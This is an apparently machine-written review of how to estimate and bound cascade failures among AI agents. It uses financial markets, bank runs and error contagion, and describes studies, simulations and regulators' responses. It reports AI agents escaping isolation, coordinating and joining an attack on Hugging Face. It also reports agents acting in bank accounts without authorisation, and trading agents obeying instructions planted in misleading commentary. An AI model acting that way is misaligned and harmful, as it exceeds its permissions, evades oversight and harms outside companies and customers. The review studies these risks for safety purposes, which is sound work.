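For a cascade model, the total number of failures matters more than the worst query. Even if each query has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, and the estimated return period of large cascades would be off by the same factor.

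The forecasts also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose users ask similar things every month, but agents receive much of their input from other agents. When one fails, the others start to receive queries that were rare or absent in the tests. The start rate measured in quiet conditions would then be too low during a cascade, much as Danielsson argues that models of normal days fail in a banking crisis. Developers have also replaced the 2024 models that Jones and colleagues tested, and each new model needs its own measurement.

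### Estimating a small probability from few samples

The first step of that method is expensive when p is small. If p is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary samples contain no failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model in which the behaviour is common, and then correct for the alteration. The estimate is

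p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(x)·P(x)/Q(x) over k sampled answers

where h(x) is 1 if answer x shows the behaviour and 0 if not, P(x) is the probability of x under the original model, and Q(x) is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the behaviour appears in 1 in 10,000 of the original model's answers and in half of the altered model's. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 show it. Each of these is weighted by P/Q, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The ratios average 0.0002, so adding them up and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original rate. If all the ratios were equal, the standard error would be 4.5% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about 5 million answers to match that. Real ratios vary widely, and a few large ones can make up most of the sum, which makes the estimate less precise. In Angell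 and colleagues' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

They also tested how much a single answer per request can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, first taking only each model's most likely answer and then sampling 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
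|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second and third models tie on one try but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 tries. A ranking from a quick test can therefore change at the scale of deployment.

Wording has an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst of the 25 wordings. Agents reword a task whenever they hand it on, so a start rate measured on human wording may differ greatly from the rate in a population of agents.

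Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst probability among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But each request had 25 wordings, so a random split almost always puts some wordings of the same request in both groups. The test is therefore good evidence that forecasts carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but much weaker evidence that they carry over to new requests.

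The method needs access to the model's internal weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. It also relies on a second model to decide which answers are harmful. If the second model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the original model's harmless answers, no estimate can fall below about 0.1%, however rare the behaviour is. The experiments covered only single questions and answers, while an agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which changes what it sees next.

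### Models that make the same mistakes

Start rates for single models are not enough if many agents fail at the same moment for the same reason. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of common shock for language models that trade.

Seven models each ran five times through the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model's trades were averaged over the five runs of each scenario, and the part explained by the price gap was removed. The remainder was the model's departure from simply trading towards the true value. The correlation of these remainders was then calculated for each of the 21 pairs of models.

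Averaging over more models cannot remove the part of the remainders that the models share, as with correlated crises. Ross and colleagues found that the variance of the average cannot fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. The ratio implies an average correlation, ρ, of about 0.48, so averaging any number of such models reduces the variance at most about as much as averaging two independent ones.

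Correlation between agents' errors can make large failures much more likely. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of a serious error on a given day, ten err per day on average. If they err independently, half of them will practically never err on the same day. Now suppose they err independently on only 52% of days, and on the other 48% a single draw decides whether all of them err or none do, which gives a correlation ρ of 0.48. The average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 err together about once in 200 days. Other patterns with the same correlation would give different figures, so ρ alone does not determine how likely large failures are.

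More capable models were also more correlated with each other. A pair's average capability, measured by general benchmarks unrelated to finance, explained about half of the variation in correlation, and having the same developer made no significant difference. If that holds, buying models from several companies gives an ecosystem little protection. The evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each of the seven models appears in six pairs. Averaging five runs also removed some independent variation, so the correlation between single decisions is probably below 0.48. The shared remainder can also include sensible responses to trends or news, so it is not always a shared mistake.

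Ross and colleagues next built a simulated market to test how correlated traders affect prices. Over 100 rounds, the true value of one asset jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. The traders were copies of one language model mixed with noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When all of them were, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

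In a second version, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary each round, each containing a claim that the signal of true value was 25 to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. The average gap in markets with only language models was now five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders. Every trade had moved the price towards the true value under neutral commentary, but under the misleading commentary the share fell to 68% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for its Claude Sonnet 4.6.

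This measures how much damage a shared false input does once it arrives, but not how often one arrives, which an analyst would also need to estimate the rate of common shocks. Part of the effect may come from agents obeying instructions, because the commentary contained an instruction to trade on the lower figure. The results would apply to a real market only if deployed agents read the same sources and nobody bet against them. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real traders adapt and that their market had a single asset and a simplified supply of buyers and sellers.

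### A run on a fund

Agents can also cause one another to fail without exchanging messages, if each acts on what it expects the others to do. Economists model a run on an investment fund this way. Suppose investors who withdraw early get 95 each, while those who stay get 110 if few others withdraw and 60 if many do, because the fund must then sell assets at low prices. Each investor does best by doing what most of the others do, so "everyone stays" and "everyone withdraws" are both stable outcomes. If the fund is very weak or very strong, the best choice no longer depends on the others, and investors do better to withdraw from a very weak fund and stay in a very strong one.

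*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, replaced the human investors in such a game with two kinds of AI agent. Some used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, updating its estimate of each action's payoff. The others were language models, which reasoned from a description of the situation.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by Anand and colleagues, shows that when the fund could default, all the Q-learning agents withdrew, even when the fund was strong. The team attributes this to the "hot stove effect", named after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too.

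Suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times in ten and nothing when there is a default. An agent has correctly learned that staying pays 1.8 on average, and it moves its estimate halfway to each new result. One default cuts the estimate to 0.9, which is below 1, so the agent starts to withdraw. It then gets no new results from staying that could correct the estimate, except when it happens to experiment.

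The language models never withdrew from a strong fund, and default risk did not affect them. In the middle range, where both outcomes are stable, they failed to coordinate because copies of the same model with the same instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Some withdrew and some stayed. Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength made their decisions more alike. An agent with a low estimate can infer that others probably have low ones too, so its own information helps it predict their behaviour.

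This experiment helps set the thresholds in a cascade model, meaning how bad conditions must get before an agent joins a run. The Q-learning agents learned a threshold so low during training that they ran without any trigger. An analyst who watched only their withdrawals might mistake the run for contagion and estimate a high branching ratio, when each agent had learned the same caution separately.

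The result depends on the payoffs, the training history and the information that agents receive. With a different learning rate or more experimentation, the Q-learning agents might not start a run. Deployed language models might coordinate on a run if they could see one another's withdrawals or read the same alarming headline, which the game did not include. Ross and colleagues found different models acting alike, while Anand and colleagues found copies of one model acting differently. These findings are compatible because the traders shared a signal of the right answer, while the investors had to guess what the others would do. The correlation between agents therefore depends on both the task and the model, and an analyst has to measure it separately for each task and model.

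### How errors pass from agent to agent

Several experiments from 2026 measured transmission directly. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told an agent that k of its 10 peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and asked whether it would adopt the claim too. They took the probability of adoption from the model's word probabilities instead of sampling answers.

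Adoption stayed near zero when there were few peers and then rose steeply as their number grew, which is the behaviour that Watts's threshold model assumes. For a plausible claim, adoption reached 50% with three expert peers, but it took about nine unreliable ones. The agent's instructions mattered even more. An agent told to be trusting of others adopted even implausible claims from a single peer, and one told to be highly sceptical never adopted any.

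In a network where everyone has ten neighbours, one sentence in the agents' instructions can change the starting branching ratio from zero to several. If agents adopt a belief only when at least three neighbours hold it, a single believer convinces nobody, but if they adopt it from a single neighbour at least half the time, the first believer convinces at least five others on average.

A model that added the separate effects of claim, source and instructions explained 92% of the variation in thresholds across 27 combinations, so an analyst could estimate seven numbers instead of 27. On a second language model, Mistral-7B, this additive model explained 80%. The thresholds also differed between the two language models, so a value measured on one does not apply to another. Both language models are small by current standards.

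Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 agents and had each one decide through a fresh call to the model. Near the boundary between claims that spread and claims that do not, the same claim under the same conditions sometimes took over the population and sometimes died out. This is the two-peaked pattern that Burkholz and colleagues derived in theory. With agents, a researcher can rerun the population until both peaks are visible and count how often each outcome occurs.

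Claims also spread further in networks where linked agents tend to share neighbours, reaching 67% of the agents on average, against 43% in random networks with the same number of links. This is because an agent in a clustered network is more likely to hear a claim from several peers at once.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in teams of agents working on a shared task and tracked which agents repeated it or relied on it. In their model, each upstream agent that holds the error passes it on with probability β per round, independently of the others, so an agent that reads output from k such agents adopts the error that round with probability 1 − (1 − β)^k. An agent holding the error drops it with probability δ per round. They fitted β and δ to the observed spread.

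| How the agents are connected | β | δ | Agents holding the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through one central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| In layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| In layers, with links inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Directly with one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

β is the chance per round that an agent picks up an error from a given agent it reads, and δ is the chance per round that it drops the error. The error spreads at first if β times the number of agents that each agent reads is larger than δ. (In uneven networks, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix replaces that number.) At a δ of 0.025, an agent keeps the error for 40 rounds on average and can pass it on in each of them. If six agents all read one another, the error then spreads when β exceeds 0.005, and the fitted value of 0.37 is 74 times as high.

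These rates are far higher than the thresholds of Banerjee and Moghaddas suggest, probably because the agents in Xie and colleagues' teams received one another's output as working material. An agent that builds on another agent's figure has less occasion to question it than one asked directly whether to believe it. The fitted β also ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 between layouts, so an analyst can't apply a value measured in one layout to another. Because the error was planted, the experiments don't measure how often such errors arise on their own.

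The low recovery rates agree with two other findings. Banerjee and Moghaddas added permanent believers to their population until a claim took over, then removed those believers, and the claim stayed. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which agents store and republish a false claim, so that others find apparent evidence for it after the original source has gone. A branching process in which each failure gets one chance to spread would understate such cascades.

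*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one agent reads another's answer. The reading agent may adopt an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Counting only adopted errors would miss both the corrections and the new errors that arise in the exchange.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether such local measurements can be combined into a forecast, in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They measured how each agent responds to errors in its input, combined the responses according to who passes work to whom, and predicted how strongly errors would affect the final answer. They tested this on six arrangements of agents, three base models and ten kinds of knowledge and reasoning task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.84, against 0.47 for a regression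 that predicted the outcome directly. This supports fitting the mechanism first and computing the large events from it, as analysts do for power grids. But the rank correlation would be just as high if every prediction were ten times too low, and teams working on a set task are much smaller than an agent ecosystem.

With enough reruns, sampling error becomes very small. If the chance that an error passes along one link is 0.09, then 100,000 trials measure it to within about 2%. Reruns do not measure the number of links, because that depends on how many other agents use each agent's output after deployment. The table assumes a Poisson branching process.

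| Agents that use each agent's output | R | Mean cascade size | Chance that a cascade reaches 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.8 | practically none |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 11 | 0.99 | 100 | 7% |
| 12 | 1.08 | no limit | more than 14% |

A developer who tests agents with ten partners each would correctly measure R as 0.90. If customers then connect each agent to two more partners, about one cascade in seven no longer dies out on its own, even though the model, its instructions and the chance of spread per link have not changed.

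## Whether the tail of an AI agent ecosystem can be calibrated or only bounded

Laboratory tests leave out how agents will be connected after deployment. To study the tail for a whole agent ecosystem, an analyst can either assume the missing values and simulate the population, or bound the tail without estimating it. In 2026, researchers published a detailed attempt at each, both about finance.

### Simulating a whole population

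Simulation removes the shortage of data that limits every method for banking crises. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents advise clients on their savings and trade for them. A five-year run with 3,000 agents takes about eight seconds on one processor core. An analyst could simulate 10,000 years in under five hours, enough to expect about ten once-in-1,000-years events. That would make sampling error small, leaving the question of whether the simulated market behaves like a real one.

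Each simulated day has four steps.

1. Each agent forms a view of 20 American shares. One part of the view is common to all AI models, one is specific to the model's provider, and one reflects the client's circumstances.
2. If the client consults the agent that day, it updates its target mix of shares and cash.
3. Every agent checks its risk. Half of them cut their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve them once the client has lost more than 15% from an earlier peak.
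4. The agents trade, and their net orders move prices. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far, and the effect fades by 5% a day as other traders step in.

Falling prices raise volatility and deepen clients' losses, so the agents sell more. In a simplified version of the model, each price fall of 1 causes selling that lowers prices by a further κ. An initial fall of 1 therefore grows to 1/(1 − κ), which is the formula for mean cascade size with κ in place of R. Kohli's κ is proportional to the share of the market that agents run, the share of their money under such selling rules, and the effect of each sale on prices. In the full model, the effect of each extra sale shrinks as total sales grow, which limits the feedback.

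Kohli's main measure is the five-day market fall caused by agents that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It is 0.6% when agents run 1% of the market, 1.4% when they run 5% and 2.2% when they run 15%. About 250 five-day periods start each year, one per trading day, and two or three of them exceed this level, so the measure describes a bad week rather than a systemic crisis.

### Which inputs are measured

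Kohli calls the model calibrated, and many of its inputs do come from data. The table sorts the main ones by origin.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI provider's share of chatbot use | 80.5% | measured on AI, September 2026 |
| Part of the models' views common to all providers | 0.48 | measured on AI, from the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues |
| Daily share returns | 8,312 days, 1990–2022 | measured on markets |
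| Effect of orders on prices | square-root rule | research on other traders |
| How much clients trade | whole portfolio about once a year | set close to past household behaviour |
| Part of each view specific to the client | 0.4 | assumed, varied from 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Share of the market that agents run | 5% | assumed, varied from 1% to 15% |
| Agents that sell when volatility rises | 50% | assumed, with a rule that existing funds use |
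| Agents that sell after losses | 30% | assumed, with a rule like that of 1980s portfolio insurance |

The inputs measured on AI have little effect on the main result, the market-wide fall. Moving from fully independent views to a single provider barely changes the fall, and if anything reduces it. Agents mostly use their views to move money from one stock to another, so shared views crowd them into the same stocks without making them all sell at once. The market-wide fall comes from the automatic selling rules. Giving every agent such a rule raises the fall from about 1.9% to 2.8%, and tripling the agents' share of the market from 5% to 15% raises it by half. Nobody has measured how many AI agents have such rules or what share of the market they make up.

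Even where Kohli uses a measurement, an assumption can largely determine the result. One of the main results is that the views of millions of clients' agents carry as much information as those of about two independent investors. This estimate depends on the providers' shares, the common part of 0.48 and the assumed client-specific part of 0.4. If the client-specific part is 0.2, the equivalent number of independent investors falls to 1.5, and if it is 0.9, the number rises to 12.

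The strength of the price effect matters most. Halving it cuts the market-wide fall to 0.9%, and raising it by half increases the fall to 3.1%. Kohli also ran versions in which other traders withdraw when markets are volatile, so that each sale moves prices further. Every simulated market survived when withdrawal could at most double the effect of a sale, but one in three collapsed when it could triple the effect. Whether the model has a catastrophic tail therefore depends on how far other traders withdraw in a crisis, which data from quiet markets don't show.

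### What replaying past crises tests

Kohli also replayed the actual returns of the 20 shares in seven periods of market stress and added agents to each. The table shows five of these periods, with falls measured from peak to trough.

| Period | Fall without agents | Added by agents with 5% of the market | Added by agents with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the LTCM hedge fund | 25.3% | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
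| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2020, start of the pandemic | 39.7% | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2022, slow decline | 17.8% | −0.4 | −0.2 |

In this model, agents deepen fast crashes but leave slow declines about as deep or slightly shallower, because they sell early and buy back before the trough. This is a useful hypothesis about where to look for trouble, but no such agents traded in those years, so there is no recorded outcome to compare with the replay that could have counted against the model. The replayed prices also include selling by funds that followed similar rules, and some of those funds' customers might have used agents instead.

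The results partly follow from the assumptions. Doubling the agents' share of the market multiplied the extra fall in 2020 by 1.41, almost exactly the square root of two, as the assumed price rule implies. Kohli reports a 95% interval of ±1.1 around the 8.6 points, but it comes from three runs with different random draws and the same parameters, so it leaves out uncertainty about the parameters.

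A closer test would be October 1987, when investors managed between 60 and 90 billion dollars of American shares using formulas that called for selling as prices fell. An analyst could enter that amount into the model and see whether it produces a crash of about the right size. Kohli's share data start in 1990, so the replays don't include the 1987 crash.

Ordinary market statistics can't determine the agents' parameters either. Yearly volatility was 18.9% in the real data, 19.5% in the simulation without agents and 19.7% with agents running 15% of the market. Adding the agents hardly changes the match with the real data, so the match is not evidence for any particular setting of their behaviour.

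Kohli reports an out-of-sample test of an index that combines the agents' total trading, market volatility and the price effect. The test used 240 simulated markets with randomly drawn parameters. In markets not used for fitting, the index from the first half of each run explained 56% of the variation in the second half's falls. Because all 240 markets came from the same simulator and obey the same price rule, the test shows only that the index summarises the simulator well. Kohli acknowledges that the index's scale would need re-estimating on real data about agents' trades, which do not yet exist in large quantities.

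When a model's assumptions change, its comparisons between designs hold up better than its estimates of a crisis's size. Across 14 changes to the assumptions, the market-wide fall ranged from 0.9% to 3.1%, but a package of three safeguards always reduced it by 59% to 70%. The package spreads trades over five days, gives agents different selling thresholds, and caps their share of daily trading during market stress. A regulator could reasonably use such a model to choose between safeguards without trusting its estimates of size, although all 14 versions share the same basic structure.

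### A loss that a larger fleet does not dilute

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a bound instead. They study fleets of agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products share. They prove that the shared model sets a floor under the fleet's expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst small share of cases, no matter how large the fleet grows. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

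A simplified example shows why. Suppose each agent in one fleet has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. A second fleet is the same, except that a fault in the shared model also makes 30% of its agents fail in one year out of fifty. The table gives the average share of each fleet that fails in the worst 1% of years.

| Number of agents | Independent failures only | With a fault in the shared model |
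|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 30% |
| 1 million | 1.03% | 30% |

Independent failures average out as the fleet grows, but the shared fault does not. This result needs no data on past crises, only the assumption that the shared fault exists. The size of the effect depends on how often the fault occurs. If it occurred once in 1,000 years instead of once in 50, the last column would be about 4% for the largest fleet. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and call calibration to data from deployed agents and markets the central open problem.

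A floor also differs from the upper limit on exposure that an insurer or regulator usually wants. A floor shows that the worst cases are at least this bad, given the fault, but an analyst needs an upper limit to know whether the system can survive.

Some of the theorems rest on assumptions that go beyond the evidence. One assumes that irreversible failures arrive at a fixed rate that monitoring cannot change, so the chance of suffering one over a given period is the same under every monitoring policy. At 1% a year, that chance would be 39% over fifty years. The assumption is too strong where a control can delay a payment or trade for a few minutes, because monitors may then stop an irreversible action before it happens.

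Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model, while Kohli found that dividing clients among ten equal providers barely changed the market-wide fall in prices. The two results mostly concern different dangers. When Kohli fed false bad news to one provider's agents, prices fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When the false news reached all providers, prices fell by about 1.2 to 1.3% however the clients were divided. Using several models limits the damage from a fault in one of them, but it does little against misinformation that every model accepts or selling rules that every agent follows.

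### The worth of a thousand agents

A shared model also reduces what an analyst can learn by watching many agents. If an operator runs 1,000 agents and the correlation between any two agents' failures is 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20 independent agents. A million agents with the same correlation are also equivalent to about 20.

If 2% of the 1,000 agents fail in a given week, the standard error of that rate is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points if the agents failed independently. The operator can't tell from that week whether the long-run rate is 0.5% or 5%. Observing more weeks helps only if conditions vary from week to week and the agents stay the same.

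### Agents that adapt and models that change

Agents respond to one another, so a parameter measured in one population can change in the next. Nagaraj and Lee model this with deference, the weight an agent gives to what its peers do. Suppose 1% of agents would fail on their own, and a deference of d raises each agent's chance of failing by d times the share of its peers that fail. The total share that fails, x, is then 1% + d·x, which gives x = 1%/(1 − d). At a deference of 0.5, 2% of agents fail. If stress raises deference to 0.9, 10% fail, although the agents' own error rate is unchanged. A laboratory that measured deference in calm conditions would underestimate failures under stress by a factor of five.

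Attackers also adapt to fleet size. Nagaraj and Lee note that a larger fleet is a more attractive target when the prize grows with fleet size and the cost of an attack does not. If an attack costs 100,000 dollars and yields 10 dollars per agent, nobody gains by attacking a fleet of fewer than 10,000 agents. Years without an attack on a fleet of 1,000 would then give no information about the risk to a fleet of 100,000.

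Developers also replace the models themselves. Suppose an agent ecosystem has run for 500 days without a system-wide failure. The zero-event bound puts the daily probability below 3/500, or 0.6%. Over a year, that allows a probability of up to

1 − (1 − 0.006)^365 = 89%

Lowering this limit to 10% would take about 28 years without a failure, with similar conditions every day. If the operator switches to a new model after 180 days and the old record no longer applies, the limit rises to 99.8%.

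AI models can change a lot over a 500-day record. On the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research institute, the best score rose from about 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, roughly as much as in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. Ross and colleagues found that more capable trading models are more correlated, so the correlation may have risen over the same period. Developers can rerun their laboratory tests on each new model within days, but analysts have to restart a record of quiet days unless they can argue that the old and new models fail in the same way.

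### One incident with 1,200 agents

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported the following month that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

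The event is strong evidence against any cascade model that assumes such agents are independent because their developer meant to keep them apart. If the agents had decided independently, each with a 1% chance of joining, 12 would have joined on average, and it would have been practically impossible for 700 to join.

The incident's size is harder to interpret because 58% of the agents joined, and the developer chose how many agents there were. With 120,000 agents, 70,000 could have joined if all of them could read the same messages, or still 700 if they worked in separate groups. The number of agents that joined also isn't a loss, so the incident doesn't help estimate a tail index for losses.

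The incident is consistent with almost any value of the transmission parameter R. If every agent that joined did so because another had, and any agent in a large population can influence any other, then each agent avoids joining with probability e^(−Rz), where z is the share that eventually joins. This gives z = 1 − e^(−Rz), so a z of 0.58 implies an R of 1.5. If instead all the agents saw the same opportunity and each decided alone, with a 58% chance of joining, R is zero and the whole event was a common shock. The exchange of messages makes some influence likely, but the number of agents that joined does not show how much. If OpenAI kept the agents' saved states, it could restart them with and without the messages and measure the difference.

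A single event is least informative about frequency. As with a single crisis in one country's record, the 95% interval for the expected number of events runs from 0.025 to 5.6. If the event came from 100 comparable tests, the rate per test could be from about 0.03% to 5.5%. If it came from 10,000, both limits would be about a hundred times lower. To say more about the rate, an analyst would need to know how many comparable tests were run, including the uneventful ones.

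The event is also subject to selection bias. The agents were working on hacking tasks, so the rate would not apply to agents that book travel or answer customers. The attack reached an outside company, which had its own reasons to notice and disclose it, while similar behaviour that stayed inside a developer's systems could remain unknown. A tail fitted to publicly reported incidents would then give too much weight to large events relative to small ones.

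### What authorities are doing

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee that had asked for AI-specific stress tests, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that such tests are useful. She wrote that the Bank was working through scenarios for AI investment and adoption, and developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when trading agents would herd. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was still considering a stress test of AI's effects.

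Project Logos, the project with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These agents could react in ways that Kohli's fixed rules leave out, including ways their designers did not expect. The project would still have to assume how human traders and lenders respond, so it can measure the agents' behaviour better than it can measure the market's tail.

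The Bank is also setting up a permanent team of about six to ten people to simulate how market participants affect one another in a crisis, as *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses* reports. The simulations represent banks and funds, so the team could add AI agents to them.

Adoption is easier to observe. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, surveyed financial firms and published the results in October 2026. Business Quarter reports these shares of respondents.

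| How much the firm's AI agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures help place the risk in the future, since hardly any agents act with broad autonomy yet. They can't replace Kohli's assumed market share of 5%, because they count firms and don't measure how much money those firms' agents control.

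The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also judged that agents' role in the most important financial functions remains limited, but it was more worried about the future. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites recent incidents as further illustration of how hard it is to control single agents and the interactions between many. Jonathan Hall, a committee member, warned the same month that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

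US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a similar warning in a speech in Milan on 16 November. In the Fed's latest survey of its market contacts, 87% had named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. On trading, Barr was concerned that a few models trained on overlapping data could respond alike to the same news, but he said few firms yet use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

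He also described how customers' agents could cause a bank run. An agent that detects a sign of weakness can move a deposit at once, and if many customers use similar agents, a run could happen in minutes, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026).

The speed of a run affects calibration as well as supervision. Authorities had hours or days to stop some banking crises, so those crises are missing from the historical record. In the earlier example they stopped half of all potential crises, so if runs by agents finish before anyone can act, crises become twice as frequent even if runs start no more often. A tail fitted to historical crises would be too light for that system.

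Barr said large banks already find agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the bank can verify. Infobae notes that he gave no number of incidents. Banks could estimate a start rate for this kind of failure by counting both these attempts and legitimate agent actions, but no such counts are public yet.

Authorities can also impose a bound where none can be estimated. Barr called for technical limits on what an agent may do. If agents together could withdraw no more than 5% of a bank's deposits a day, they would need nearly five days to withdraw the share that Silicon Valley Bank lost in one, although customers could still withdraw money themselves. Breeden has said that authorities are considering market-wide limits or "kill switches" on AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

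Such limits have drawbacks if they are too tight. In Kohli's simulations, a strict cap on agents' share of daily trading reduced the market-wide fall by 59% but restricted trading on 54% of days. A looser cap, combined with slower trades and varied selling rules, reduced the fall by 63% and restricted trading on only 0.7% of days. Unlike an estimated probability, a cap holds for every model and every cause, provided operators enforce it and agents cannot get around it.

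### Which parameters can be measured

The table sorts the parameters of a cascade model for agents by the evidence that could set them. The sample sizes assume independent events.

| Evidence | Parameter | How to set it, and what limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable now | How often one agent fails on a given kind of input | Repeated runs, again for each new model |
| Measurable now | Chance that an error passes along one link | Restarts with and without the message, valid for the layout and instructions tested |
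| Measurable now | Correlation between models' errors | Several models on the same task, which may differ on another task |
| Measurable now | Each provider's share of use | Usage data, which miss products that run on the same underlying model |
| Measurable with incident reporting | How often failures start in deployment | About 100 incidents for a margin of 20%, plus the number of agents running |
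| Measurable with incident reporting | Number of agents that use each agent's output | Logs from deployed systems |
| Measurable with incident reporting | R in ordinary conditions | About 140 cascades for a margin of 0.05 if R is near 0.9, including those that stopped at once |
| Measurable with incident reporting | Share of joint failures due to a common shock | The order of messages and failures, and restarts where operators keep saved states |
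| Boundable only | Yearly probability of a system-wide failure | Up to 89% after 500 quiet days |
| Boundable only | How often a fault appears in a shared model | The zero-event bound, starting again with each new model |
| Boundable only | Transmission and market liquidity during a crisis | Ranges from simulations and scenarios |
| Boundable only | Tail index of losses | About 380 large cascades for a margin of 10%, so only worst cases under stated assumptions |
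| Boundable only | Largest possible loss | Enforced caps on what agents may trade, spend or withdraw |
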